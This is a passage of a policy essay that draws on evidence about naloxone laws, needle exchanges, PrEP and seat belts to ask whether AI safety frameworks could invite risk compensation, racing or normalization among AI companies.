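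Drug harm consists of many separate injuries, crimes and deaths. Officials can count them, notice that a policy is failing and change it. A sum of small harms is a poor description of the risk that an AI system escapes human control and kills most people. That would happen only once, and nobody could use the death toll to correct the policy.

We can rescue the formula by replacing harm with the probability of disaster. If each new model has a 1% chance of causing one, ten models together have a 9.6% chance. If we halve the chance per model and double the number of models, the total is 9.5%, so the break-even rule still works as a rough guide, but only if the chances are small and independent. Twenty models trained similarly may share a flaw, in which case most of the risk comes with the first model powerful enough for the flaw to matter. And since the disaster hasn't happened, nobody can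 tell from observation whether the chance per model is 1% or 0.01%.

The other problem is that the formula doesn't account for speed. If companies build the same ten models in two years instead of three, the amount of activity and the formula's total stay the same, but people have less time to prepare. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, faster development gives safety researchers less time to work with the models at each level of capability, so they will probably know less when the next level arrives.

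*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. It includes two kinds of danger. One builds up each month that an AI model of a given ability is in use, and the other comes with each step to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and it can continue while work on stronger models pauses. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. If a framework shortened it to 15, safety researchers would lose a sixth of their time, although the world would also be exposed to the intermediate models for three months less. A framework could therefore do net harm by making models arrive sooner, even if it didn't cause anyone to build more of them.

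### When a safer product feeds demand for the dangerous one

The break-even formulas give the amount of extra activity that would cancel a safeguard's benefit, but not the amount to expect. In *Harm Reduction*, Cawley and Dragone (2023) address that second question for products that replace an addictive drug with a less harmful one, such as e-cigarettes for smokers or methadone for heroin users.

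In this model, a person weighs today's pleasure against the price and the future consequences. Smoking and vaping both add to a stock of addiction and a stock of health damage, and both stocks fade over time. The more addicted the person is, the more he enjoys the next cigarette. A unit of vaping does less direct damage than a unit of smoking but may be more or less addictive.

In the model, the effect of a safer product depends on how enjoyable it is, how addictive it is, and how well it substitutes for the original. If the pleasure of vaping isn't worth the price and the later harm, nobody vapes and nothing changes. Addictiveness has two thresholds. Below the lower one, a smoker who takes up vaping smokes less and ends up healthier. Between the two, he smokes less, but the damage from vaping outweighs the gain. Above the upper one, vaping makes him so much more addicted that he smokes more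 than before. The better vaping substitutes for smoking, the higher both thresholds are, so the more addictive it can be before it does net harm.

Vaping can only harm people who didn't already smoke, since they had no damage from cigarettes to avoid. If vaping is addictive enough, they may take up cigarettes too.

Cawley and Dragone also warn against judging early. In some of their simulations, people smoke and vape heavily at first, and smoking later drops below its old level. Researchers who evaluated vaping only in the first period would call it a failure and miss the later drop in smoking.

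The revenue, customers and data centers that AI companies build up by selling their current models are something like the stock of addiction, though the comparison is loose because the companies aren't addicted to anything. A well-protected chatbot could fund a more dangerous successor, or it could replace that successor if customers are content with it and stop paying for anything more powerful. A framework that covered only the chatbot would be much more valuable in the second case.

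### What changes when companies race

Cawley and Dragone's smoker isn't trying to out-smoke anybody. AI companies do compete, and this can change how they respond to a safeguard.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to its level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

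If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. The chance is zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams run a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Lower enmity reduces the risk. A larger μ also reduces it, because teams then gain less by skimping on safety.

The race becomes more dangerous when all the teams know one another's skill. With two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for frameworks, which encourage companies to publish what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and trust reduces enmity.

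Their model contains no safeguard, but one is easy to add. The two teams with a 50% risk each choose a precaution level of 0.5. Suppose both get a technique that cuts the chance of disaster by a fifth at every level of precaution. If they changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 40%. But cutting corners now adds less risk than before, so each team's best choice drops to 0.25 and the risk rises to 60%. A technique that halves the danger leads both teams to drop their precautions entirely, which puts the risk back at 50%. Only a technique that cuts the danger by more than half makes the race safer than it was, because by then the teams have no precautions left to drop.

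Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of this effect by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which competitors trade safety against performance. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a related model, where spending on safety determines the chance of disaster and spending on performance determines how well a company competes. Modeling Cooperation gives a hypothetical example in which every company learns to use a breakthrough in safety research, but several years later the systems they deploy are just as risky as before. This can happen because a company that can spend less for the same level of safety may take more risks to improve performance. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests RLHF as a possible real case, since it made models more reliable and may have made companies comfortable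 releasing more capable ones.

Companies can offset a safety improvement by pursuing more performance only if they aren't already at the limit of what technology allows. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* notes that some risk compensation may return if the improvement helps researchers push that limit outward, though probably less than among companies far from it. A leading company training the largest model its chips can handle may be close to the limit, but it can still trade safety for performance in other ways, such as releasing the model sooner or letting it work with less supervision.

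*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the danger doesn't affect anyone's choices, however large it is. A disaster would ruin every player no matter who caused it, so it cancels out when a player compares moving now with letting a rival go first. In such a race a safeguard should keep its full benefit, because people who already ignore a danger can't become more careless when it shrinks. But if the managers of AI companies do weigh the danger when they decide whether to cut corners, a safeguard may tempt them to cut more.

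Companies can also make promises to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of companies racing for a large prize. Safe development costs money. Unsafe development is free and faster, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Companies copy successful strategies. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, companies choose safety on their own when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, they are better off as a group if they all take the risk. Between those levels, they would be better off if everyone were safe, but most end up developing unsafely.

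Han and colleagues then let the companies agree beforehand to develop safely. If one breaks the agreement, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, but a company that made no promise faces no penalty. This arrangement greatly reduces unsafe development in the middle range. When the companies enforce the agreement themselves, the most successful strategy in the lower part of that range is to keep the promise if the other side makes it too, punish the other side if it breaks its promise, and develop unsafely if it refuses to promise. Anthropic's 2026 policy is somewhat conditional in the same way.

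The result depends on the penalty. When punishing a company for breaking its promise slows the punisher as much as the company punished, some companies make the promise and break it. The model therefore supports the Seoul commitments only if breaking them harms a company enough without a formal penalty. Han and colleagues suggest that this harm could be damage to its public reputation.

Their model also ignores harm to outsiders. A disaster in it wipes out the unsafe company's winnings but harms nobody else, which is why unsafe racing can be best for the group when the risk is as high as 30%. If a disaster could also kill thousands of people who had no part in the race, there would be much less reason to spare companies that never signed.

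## Do people take more risk when a safeguard lowers the danger?

In theory, a safeguard can make people careless enough to cancel its benefit. Researchers have looked for this kind of risk compensation among drug users, drivers and people at risk of HIV. They disagree most sharply about naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose of heroin or another opioid if someone gives it in time. Naloxone is an unusually clean test because it gives no pleasure and does nothing to a person who hasn't taken opioids, so it could tempt people into drug use only by making drug use less deadly.

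### Comparing places that changed their laws

Americans used to need their own doctor's prescription for naloxone. By mid-2017 every state had made the drug easier to get, for example by letting pharmacies supply it to anyone who asked. States did this at different times, so researchers could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a measure with the change in places that did not.

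Suppose that in the year after a state passes a naloxone law, emergency visits for opioids rise from 100 to 130 per 100,000 people. Some of that rise might have happened without the law, because the epidemic was getting worse nationwide. In a neighboring state without such a law, visits rise from 80 to 100. Subtracting the neighbor's rise of 20 from the first state's rise of 30 gives the law's estimated effect, 10 more visits per 100,000 people.

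The two states don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that visits in the first state would also have risen by 20 if it had passed no law. Because nobody can observe that, researchers can only check whether visits in the two states moved in parallel in earlier years.

| Emergency visits per 100,000 people | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 (law in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law, parallel before | 80 | 100 | 130 |
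| State with the law, already diverging | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| Neighbor without the law | 60 | 80 | 100 |

In the first row, visits were rising by 20 a year before the law, the same as next door, so the extra 10 in the third year is new. In the second row, visits were already rising by 30 a year and continued at that rate. The calculation gives 10 in both cases, but in the second the law had no effect.

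A state can pass this check and still give a misleading result if something else changes there at about the same time as the law. In the naloxone studies, the obvious candidate is fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a little of it mixed into heroin can kill. It spread through the American drug supply in the same years as the laws and reached some places earlier than others.

### More emergency visits and no fewer deaths

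In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) applied this method to American cities and reached a conclusion that angered many people in public health. They tracked monthly arrests, thefts and deaths from 2010 to 2015, and emergency visits over a slightly longer period. They controlled for lasting differences between places, national changes, a separate straight-line trend in each state, police numbers and other opioid laws.

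After a state widened access to naloxone, opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15%, arrests for possessing opioids by 17%, and arrests for selling them by 27%. Thefts in which the police recorded opioids rose by 30%, but this was only 0.4 extra thefts a month per million residents, and total theft barely changed. Deaths from opioids did not fall, and in the Midwest they rose by 14%.

Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that each use of opioids had become less likely to kill, but that people were using them more often or in stronger forms. They called this moral hazard, though "risk compensation" is more exact. They found no sign of the increases before the laws took effect. They also found no change in deaths from suicide, heart disease or road accidents, which should have changed if the laws had merely coincided with growing despair, worsening health or a general taste for risk.

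If overdoses rose by 15% and deaths stayed the same, the break-even formula implies that the laws made each overdose about 13% less deadly. A reduction that small is believable, because making naloxone easier to buy doesn't ensure that it is available at every overdose.

The journal version (Doleac and Mukherjee 2022) has a more neutral title, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*. They still report more emergency visits and theft, with "no net measurable reduction" in deaths. But they no longer give the Midwestern figure in the abstract, where they credit naloxone with "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

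### Survivors go to the hospital too

Naloxone could produce these results by encouraging riskier drug use, or by keeping alive people who use drugs just as they did before. A man it saves in March is still addicted in April, and he may overdose again, return to the emergency room, and steal to pay for heroin. Without naloxone, he would have died and added nothing to April's figures. Doleac and Mukherjee described both effects but could not separate them, so their estimates combine the two.

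People should judge the two channels very differently. In a 2018 blog post, *The moral hazard of quantitative social science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to treating drug users' survival as an unintended consequence, because saving them is the purpose of the laws. If a rise in emergency visits came entirely from survivors, it would be a sign that the laws were working.

Death counts can distinguish the channels. If nobody behaves differently, naloxone can postpone a fatal overdose but can't cause one, so total deaths since the law can't be higher than they would have been without it. A sustained rise in deaths would therefore point to riskier use, unless the survivors drew other people into drugs. This makes the 14% rise in the Midwest the most informative result in the 2018 paper.

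The Midwestern estimate is also fragile. It shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant when Doleac and Mukherjee left out Michigan, and it grew by about a third when they left out Ohio instead. In the Northeast, deaths appeared to fall after the laws, but without New York they appeared to rise by more than in the Midwest. Gelman could not see the Midwestern jump in the plotted data without the curves that Doleac and Mukherjee had drawn through the points. They later replaced those graphs with clearer ones.

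The R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* adds two statistical complaints. First, Doleac and Mukherjee had at most twelve months of data after a law, and only six for some measures. Second, a state's figures are similar from one month to the next, so sixty months from one state contain much less information than sixty independent observations would. Doleac and Mukherjee used the standard remedy, which treats all the observations from a state as one cluster when calculating margins of error, but it works poorly when there are few clusters, and the Midwest has only twelve states.

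The rise could also have come from fentanyl, which may have reached Midwestern cities in the same months as the laws. Deaths involving fentanyl in the Midwest rose by an estimated 84%. Doleac and Mukherjee suggest naloxone may have made users less careful about what was in their heroin, but a straight-line trend for each state can't account for a drug that arrives suddenly. A critique by other researchers, summarized in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?*, raised the same general concern about outside causes.

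Emergency visits are much less informative than deaths. They can rise because more people overdose, because more people survive, or because a bystander who has naloxone is more willing to call an ambulance. In *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?*, Armendariz (2026) used Swiss data to study places where people take their own drugs while trained staff watch. After a room opened, drug-related hospital stays within five kilometers fell by roughly 35%, as did stays that ended in death, but admissions for narcotics poisoning rose by a comparable amount. Armendariz's explanation is that the staff saved people who would otherwise have died of an overdose. Someone who counted only the poisonings would have concluded that the rooms made drug use more dangerous.

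### The reanalysis

Sergey Alexeev, a health economist at the University of Sydney, tried to reproduce the naloxone results and could not. In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (Alexeev, 2026), he objects to the original study's data, its dates for the laws and its statistics.

Doleac and Mukherjee had no local figures on how much naloxone people were getting, so they used Google searches. They reported that after the laws, searches for naloxone rose by 7% and searches for drug rehabilitation fell by 1.4%. Alexeev argues that Google doesn't supply such detailed local data for a topic as rare as naloxone. In the first version of the files released with his study, *Replication package* (2024), he wrote that the search data "never existed". Two months later, in *ECIN Replication Package* (2025), he changed this to "unverifiable origin", a much milder charge that means only that nobody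 can check where the numbers came from.

*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, an article in the drug policy magazine *Filter*, describes Alexeev's other findings. Opioid-related thefts in the police records were close to zero in 2015, which doesn't fit the reported rise. The hospital records had no data from fifteen states for some quarters, and the figures for ten states didn't match those in the original study. Alexeev also found that some of the dates for the laws were wrong and the calculations of statistical significance were invalid.

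He then ran his own analysis with a triple-difference design, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. In the example above, the law seemed to add 10 visits per 100,000 people. Suppose the same state had also expanded public health insurance that year, which led people to visit the emergency room more often for everything. A researcher could then look at visits for broken arms, which naloxone can't affect. If those rose by 8 per 100,000 more than in the neighboring state, the expansion probably explains 8 of the 10 extra opioid visits, leaving 2 for the law. This correction works only if the expansion affects both kinds of visit equally.

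With this design, Alexeev found that the laws did not increase opioid admissions to emergency rooms. He told Filter the result was "a very precise zero" and concluded that moral hazard from naloxone lacks empirical support.

Doleac and Mukherjee do not appear to have published a reply to Alexeev. They had answered earlier critics in *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018), an article for the institute that issued their working paper. They conceded that the date of the law was debatable in five states but said that using other dates gave nearly identical results. They also controlled for the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and found that it made no difference. These checks address some of Alexeev's complaints about timing but not his complaints about the data, because they use the same data.

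Alexeev's conclusion goes somewhat further than his result. A zero effect on emergency admissions doesn't prove that nobody took more risk, because a friend with naloxone may revive someone at home without calling for help. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a Baltimore survey in which, after naloxone training, fewer people said they would call an ambulance. More overdoses and fewer calls could therefore leave admissions unchanged. Still, the main evidence for compensation was a rise in emergency visits, and that rise disappeared when Alexeev corrected the errors he had found.

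### Did naloxone reduce deaths?

Studies disagree on the separate question of whether naloxone laws saved lives. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that another team, using yearly state-level data from 1999 to 2014, found that the laws substantially reduced deaths. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a naloxone law. Doleac and Mukherjee counted only laws that let people get naloxone without their own prescription, while *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) counts a state as having a law if any of four provisions was in force for most of the year. A state can therefore count as having a law in one study and serve as a comparison in another.

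*Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* (Xuan, Walley and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by recording when pharmacies in each Massachusetts town first dispensed naloxone without an individual prescription. Between 2013 and 2018, pharmacies in 214 of the state's 351 towns and cities did so. The quarterly opioid death rate there rose from 3.51 to 5.66 per 100,000 people, an increase of 2.15. Elsewhere it rose from 1.03 to 4.17, an increase of 3.14. A crude difference-in-differences therefore gives about one fewer death per 100,000 people each quarter in the places where pharmacies dispensed naloxone this way.

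The full analysis adjusted for many differences between the towns, including the share of deaths that involved fentanyl. Xuan and colleagues found no immediate drop in the death rate, but it then fell by 16% a year relative to its earlier trend. They found no detectable difference between the two groups' trends in the years before. But the groups were very different. Towns where pharmacies gave out naloxone averaged 28,000 people, while the other towns averaged 4,000. Coauthor Alexander Walley had signed the orders that allowed most of these pharmacies to supply naloxone. Xuan and colleagues also cite a study in Ontario that found no such reduction in deaths.

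American overdose deaths have fallen sharply since 2023, when naloxone first went on sale without a prescription. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use* (2026) reports that naloxone use did not increase relative to the number of overdoses over this period, which suggests that greater use of naloxone does not explain the fall in deaths. The number of overdoses also fell, which is hard to reconcile with strong risk compensation because that should have increased it. But there is no comparison group, and the drug market has changed in many other ways since 2023.

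### What drug users did after naloxone training

Asking people whether they take more risks is more direct than inferring it from laws and hospital records. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) used interviews with people in and around Melbourne who inject drugs. About once a year, interviewers asked participants how many times they had injected in the past seven days. During the study, some participants attended training in preventing and treating overdoses and took naloxone home.

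Colledge-Frisby and colleagues could analyze only 189 of the project's 1,328 participants. Many had not reported any training, and others had already been trained when they joined, so they had no earlier interview for comparison.

These people injected 9% less often after the training than before (a rate ratio of 0.91), when the researchers compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones and adjusted for changes in income, housing, drug treatment and other circumstances. The unadjusted average rose from 10.0 injections a week in interviews before the training to 12.9 in the first interview after it, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the earlier one covers many years and gives more weight to people who had given more interviews.

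The 95% confidence interval around this ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a 31% fall in injecting to a 20% rise. By the break-even formula, a 20% rise would cancel the benefit of naloxone if naloxone made each injection 17% less deadly. When Colledge-Frisby and colleagues used only the last interview before training, the interval was wider, with an upper end at a 56% rise. They accurately describe their findings as no evidence of compensation, but the findings are only weak evidence that compensation did not happen.

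Other studies point the same way but share some of the weaknesses. A systematic review by Tse and colleagues, as summarized by Colledge-Frisby and colleagues, found five studies that measured heroin use after people received naloxone. None of the five found an increase, and some found a modest decrease, but few of the studies in the review controlled for other changes. In one of the five, people injected on an average of 6.8 days in the month before they got naloxone and 6.6 in the month after, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. In separate interviews, though, some people in residential drug treatment in the United States said that they or their friends had taken bigger risks, such as injecting heroin laced with fentanyl.

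There are good reasons to expect little compensation in this case. An unconscious person can't give himself naloxone, so the kit he carries mainly protects his friends. Kerensky and Walley (2017), in *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, stress that naloxone puts opioid-dependent people into withdrawal, which they strongly want to avoid. It also ends the high and leaves them sick and craving more. The training could make people more careful, because it teaches them what makes an overdose likely, such as mixing opioids with sedatives.

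Even if naloxone led some people to take more risks, it would not follow that anyone should withhold it. The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn't Save Lives?* imagines a doctor in the Midwest who believes the 14% figure and has a dying patient. Letting him die would save lives on balance only if his death led more than one other user to avoid a fatal overdose, which is implausible when tens of thousands of people already die each year. A government has more options than an emergency room doctor and can provide naloxone and drug treatment together, as Doleac and Mukherjee recommended. In their data, deaths after the laws seemed to rise in places with few treatment centers and fall in places with many, although they couldn't be sure the difference was real.

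### Seat belts and car insurance

The classic claim about risk compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that people drive faster and less carefully when they feel safer in a car. Economists still call this the Peltzman effect. He examined the safety equipment, including seat belts, that the American government had begun to require in the 1960s, and concluded that it had not reduced road deaths overall. He found that fewer car occupants died per accident, but there were more accidents and more pedestrians died.

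Later researchers had better data because American states began requiring drivers to wear seat belts in different years. Cohen and Einav used those differences in a 2003 study and found that the laws reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. If belts had made drivers reckless, people outside the cars should have suffered most, since they faced the extra danger without the protection. Doleac and Mukherjee, who treat Peltzman's argument as central to their own, accept that the risk compensation Cohen and Einav found was small compared with the gain in safety.

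They also cite a very different result from a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia, which found that car insurance led to a large increase in traffic deaths. A seat belt reduces injuries in a crash, but the driver may still be hurt, wreck the car and have to pay for the damage. Insurance pays for the damage but doesn't reduce injuries. Comparing these studies suggests that people stay careful when a safeguard leaves them good reasons to avoid an accident, and become careless when it removes those reasons without making the accident less harmful.

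### HIV prevention pills

The evidence for compensation is stronger in HIV prevention. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a 2006 study by Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, which found that effective treatment more than doubled the number of sexual partners among people with HIV and contributed to a large rise in new infections. Some of this effect resembles the survival channel for naloxone, because people who would have been dead or too ill for sex were now well. But a later study by Chan, Hamilton and Papageorge found that men *without* HIV also took more sexual risks once the disease became more treatable. These men had no illness to recover from, so their behavior is better evidence of compensation.

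Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a pill that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Most early trials gave half the participants a placebo, so participants didn't know whether they were protected and had no reason to behave differently. The PROUD trial in England was designed to avoid this problem. McCormack and colleagues, who reported its results in 2016, randomly assigned 544 gay and bisexual men to receive PrEP either immediately or after a year, and the men knew which group they were in.

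Three men caught HIV in the group that started PrEP at once, compared with 20 in the group that waited, an 86% lower rate of infection. The two groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections. The men's reports showed some sign of compensation, since 21% of those on PrEP had had receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous three months, compared with 12% of those who were waiting. But any change in behavior did not come close to canceling the protection.

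Studies of PrEP in ordinary use have found larger changes. Traeger and colleagues (2019) compared rates of infections such as gonorrhea, chlamydia and syphilis before and after people joined a large PrEP program in the Australian state of Victoria, and found a 41% rise. Much of the increase came from the frequent testing of people on PrEP, which finds infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. After adjusting for testing, the rise was 12%. Holt and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney between 2013 and 2017, as PrEP became common there. Among men with casual partners, the share who always used condoms with them fell from 46% to 31%.

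Unlike PROUD, the later studies did not assign people at random, so other causes may account for part of the change. But PROUD might also have underestimated compensation. The men who enrolled were already taking a lot of risks, as the 20 infections in the waiting group show, so they had less caution to give up than later users. The trial also compared individuals over a single year, which is too short for a whole community's habits to change.

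PrEP still reduced HIV. In New South Wales, new diagnoses among gay and bisexual men fell by about a quarter in the year after a rapid rollout. But PrEP is a case of partial coverage. A man who stops using condoms because he takes PrEP still has good protection against HIV, but he loses protection against the other infections that condoms prevent.

### Would an AI company compensate?

People can respond to a safeguard only if they know about it and believe that it works. The men in PROUD knew what they were taking, while many heroin users may never have heard that their state had passed a naloxone law. An AI company is well informed about its protections because its own staff build and test them. But if Collman and colleagues are right about overconfidence, the staff may trust those protections more than they should.

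For people to take more risk, the safeguard must also remove a fear that was holding them back. Many gay men used condoms mainly because of HIV, so PrEP took away their main reason to use them. Someone who injects heroin every day despite the danger has much less caution to relax. It is harder to say how much fear holds AI companies back. If competition already pushes them to build and release models as fast as they can, a new safeguard can't make them go much faster. But OpenAI held back some of its work on Astra, and it released the model once it judged the safeguards good enough.

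That release resembles swapping condoms for PrEP. OpenAI stopped keeping the model from the public when it had another precaution to put in place. The policy was meant to work this way, so the release alone doesn't show that the company became careless. Such a swap does harm if the new precaution covers less than the old one. Keeping a model from the public prevents every kind of misuse by the public, including kinds nobody has thought of, while training it to refuse hacking requests prevents only the misuse it detects.

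Compensation is also more likely when the extra risk brings a large reward and is easy to take. A driver who speeds gains a few minutes, while an AI company that releases a model a month early may gain customers from a rival. Its managers can change a release date or shorten a round of tests in an afternoon. AI companies also face no obvious counterpart to the withdrawal that naloxone causes. When a safeguard stops a misused model just in time, the company suffers nothing that would make it want to avoid another close call, unless customers or officials hear about it and react.

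Car insurance may be the closest of these comparisons, because most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company. The main threat to managers themselves is blame, through lawsuits, lost customers, new laws and damaged reputations. A safeguard that makes a model less dangerous reduces the blame by reducing the harm, much as a seat belt reduces a driver's injuries. A framework that mainly helped a company show afterward that it had followed a responsible procedure would work more like insurance, because the company would have less to lose from a disaster that was just as bad for everyone else.

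## Does making an activity safer make it more accepted?

A safeguard can affect people who never use it. When a city opens a needle exchange or an AI company publishes a safety framework, other people see that somebody responsible has made arrangements for the activity, and they may view it more favorably. Opponents of harm reduction have worried about this for decades, usually saying that harm reduction "sends the wrong message".

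The objection is still common. R Street Institute's *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy* (2025) lists it among the four main arguments that American lawmakers, citizens and advocates use against harm reduction. The others are that it hurts communities, hurts individuals, and enables people to take drugs.

### Two objections in one phrase

People who say that needle exchange "sends the wrong message" may be predicting that it will weaken the stigma against drugs, so that more people take them. They may also be making a moral judgment that a government shouldn't appear to help people do something wrong, whatever the results.

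MacCoun (2012) distinguishes these with three questions, which he first asked in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* and repeats in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*. Would you still oppose needle exchange if new evidence showed that it reduced total harm? If so, would you oppose it even if drug use didn't rise? If so, would you oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless? Someone who answers no to the first question cares about total harm. Someone who answers yes to all three objects to drug use itself, so no study of needle exchanges should change their mind.

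The political scientist James Q. Wilson seems to have held a view close to the second position, at least on drug legalization. MacCoun and Reuter (2001), in *Philosophical Underpinnings*, quote his argument that legalizing drugs undercuts a moral message, because tobacco shortens a life but "cocaine alters one's soul".

MacCoun also surveyed 1,050 Californians by telephone in 2004, asking each about one of four risky activities. Half of those asked about heroin favored giving users clean needles, and 85% favored trying to stop people from using it. Of those asked about skateboarding, 86% favored building parks with safety equipment and 23% favored trying to stop it. In a second survey, people who called an activity disgusting, immoral, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer, and disgust was the best predictor. Liberal students' views also depended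 on the activity. They preferred harm reduction for heroin but not for ritual female circumcision.

MacCoun concluded that opposition comes more from moral outrage than from calculation about consequences. That may be true of most opponents, but their prediction could still be correct. A man who finds heroin disgusting can be right that a needle exchange will lead his neighbors to tolerate heroin use.

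Other surveys suggest how that could happen. The psychologists Jordan Wylie and Ana Gantman asked Americans about smoking, gun ownership and risky sex, and described the results in Scientific American's *Changing Perceptions about Harm Can Temper Moral Outrage*. Some people thought such an activity would be wrong even if it did no harm. Others objected because of the harm and said a harmless version would be perfectly acceptable. The second group should become more accepting as an activity becomes safer. But the questions were hypothetical, and nobody followed the respondents to see whether their opinions changed when an activity actually became safer.

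If safety frameworks made AI safe, people who objected only to the danger would be right to stop objecting. Normalization does harm when approval rises by more than the danger falls, or when people also start to accept dangers that the safeguards don't reduce.

### What to look for

Risk compensation and normalization call for different evidence.

| | Risk compensation | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
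| Whose behavior or opinion changes | People the safeguard protects | People in general |
| Early sign | Less caution | More approval, less perceived danger |
| Later sign | More frequent or riskier use | New participants |
| What has to happen first | Users believe the safeguard works | People notice that others accept the activity |

Overdose deaths and emergency visits would rise in either case, so they can't distinguish the two. A survey of people who don't take drugs would be much more useful.

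American schools that gave out condoms provided a small test of both effects. The Institute of Medicine explains that the condoms might have made sex seem less dangerous, or made students more aware of how many of their classmates were having it. Four studies found little evidence that more students had sex as a result. In Seattle, students took many condoms from baskets and vending machines at school but didn't use condoms more often overall, perhaps because they had been getting them elsewhere. The Seattle result is weak evidence about risk compensation, because students had nothing to compensate for if sex became no safer. But the school handed out the condoms in full view, and any message this sent doesn't seem to have led more students to have sex.

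### Needle exchanges and overdose deaths

*Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) reports the most awkward finding for supporters of needle exchange. The United States has no official list of exchanges, so Packham, an economist, compiled one from a directory, old maps and inquiries to the programs. She identified 86 openings in 79 counties between 2009 and 2016, and used difference-in-differences to compare those counties with others that had no exchange.

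HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2% after an exchange opened, but opioid deaths rose by 21.6%. The table gives her main estimates as changes per 100,000 people per year.

| | All 79 counties | 46 urban counties | 33 rural counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV diagnoses | −0.96 | −1.15 | −0.31 |
| Opioid deaths | +2.12 | +1.40 | +2.51 |

By these figures the exchanges did more harm than good, since they prevented about one HIV diagnosis for every two deaths they caused.

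Packham stresses that deaths rose most in rural counties, where drug treatment is hard to find, but her estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The urban increase could be zero, and the gap between the urban and rural figures is smaller than its margin of error. Her evidence that timing mattered is stronger. The increase came mainly from the 55 counties that opened exchanges in 2013 or later, by which time fentanyl had arrived in the United States and would have made extra injecting more dangerous.

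The HIV result is less secure than the one for deaths. Packham tried 105 versions of the analysis, varying the sample, the comparison counties and the method. Opioid deaths rose in all of them, and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level in 76. HIV fell in most versions, but only 24 of the HIV estimates were significant at even the looser 10% level. The fall is also surprisingly large. Packham notes that injecting accounts for only about 10% of HIV cases on average, so a fall of 15% or more would exceed all the infections from needles in a typical county. The estimate could still be right if injecting caused a much larger share of cases in these counties, or if the exchanges also prevented sexual transmission by handing out condoms and testing people.

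### Did the exchanges make drug use more acceptable?

Packham suggests several ways a needle exchange could increase drug use. Free needles make injecting cheaper. Visitors may feel less stigma, and they meet other users who may introduce them to new dealers and stronger drugs. The exchange might also attract users from nearby, or lead users to expect leniency from the local police.

The last of these is close to what critics of AI frameworks fear. An official body has provided for the activity, and people conclude that the authorities no longer mind it. But Packham did not measure stigma or what anyone thought of the police, and she says that she could not observe drug use or users' social networks directly. She inferred that drug use rose from other records:

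- Arrests for possessing opioids rose by between 12.7% and 28%.
- Emergency visits for opioids rose in states where exchanges opened.
- At one exchange, in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to drug treatment.
- Most of the Portsmouth clients lived locally, so the exchange probably hadn't drawn many users from other counties.

The arrests are hard to reconcile with more lenient policing, which should have reduced them unless drug use rose enough to offset the leniency. The emergency visits are ambiguous, as they were for naloxone, and Packham acknowledges that they may partly reflect deaths the exchanges prevented. Her evidence is consistent with cheaper injecting, new contacts, or less stigma, and gives no particular reason to favor the stigma explanation.

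### Was it the exchanges at all?

Counties don't open needle exchanges at random. Suppose fentanyl reached one Ohio county a year before its neighbors, and officials alarmed by the deaths opened an exchange. Deaths would rise after the opening even if the exchange did nothing to cause them.

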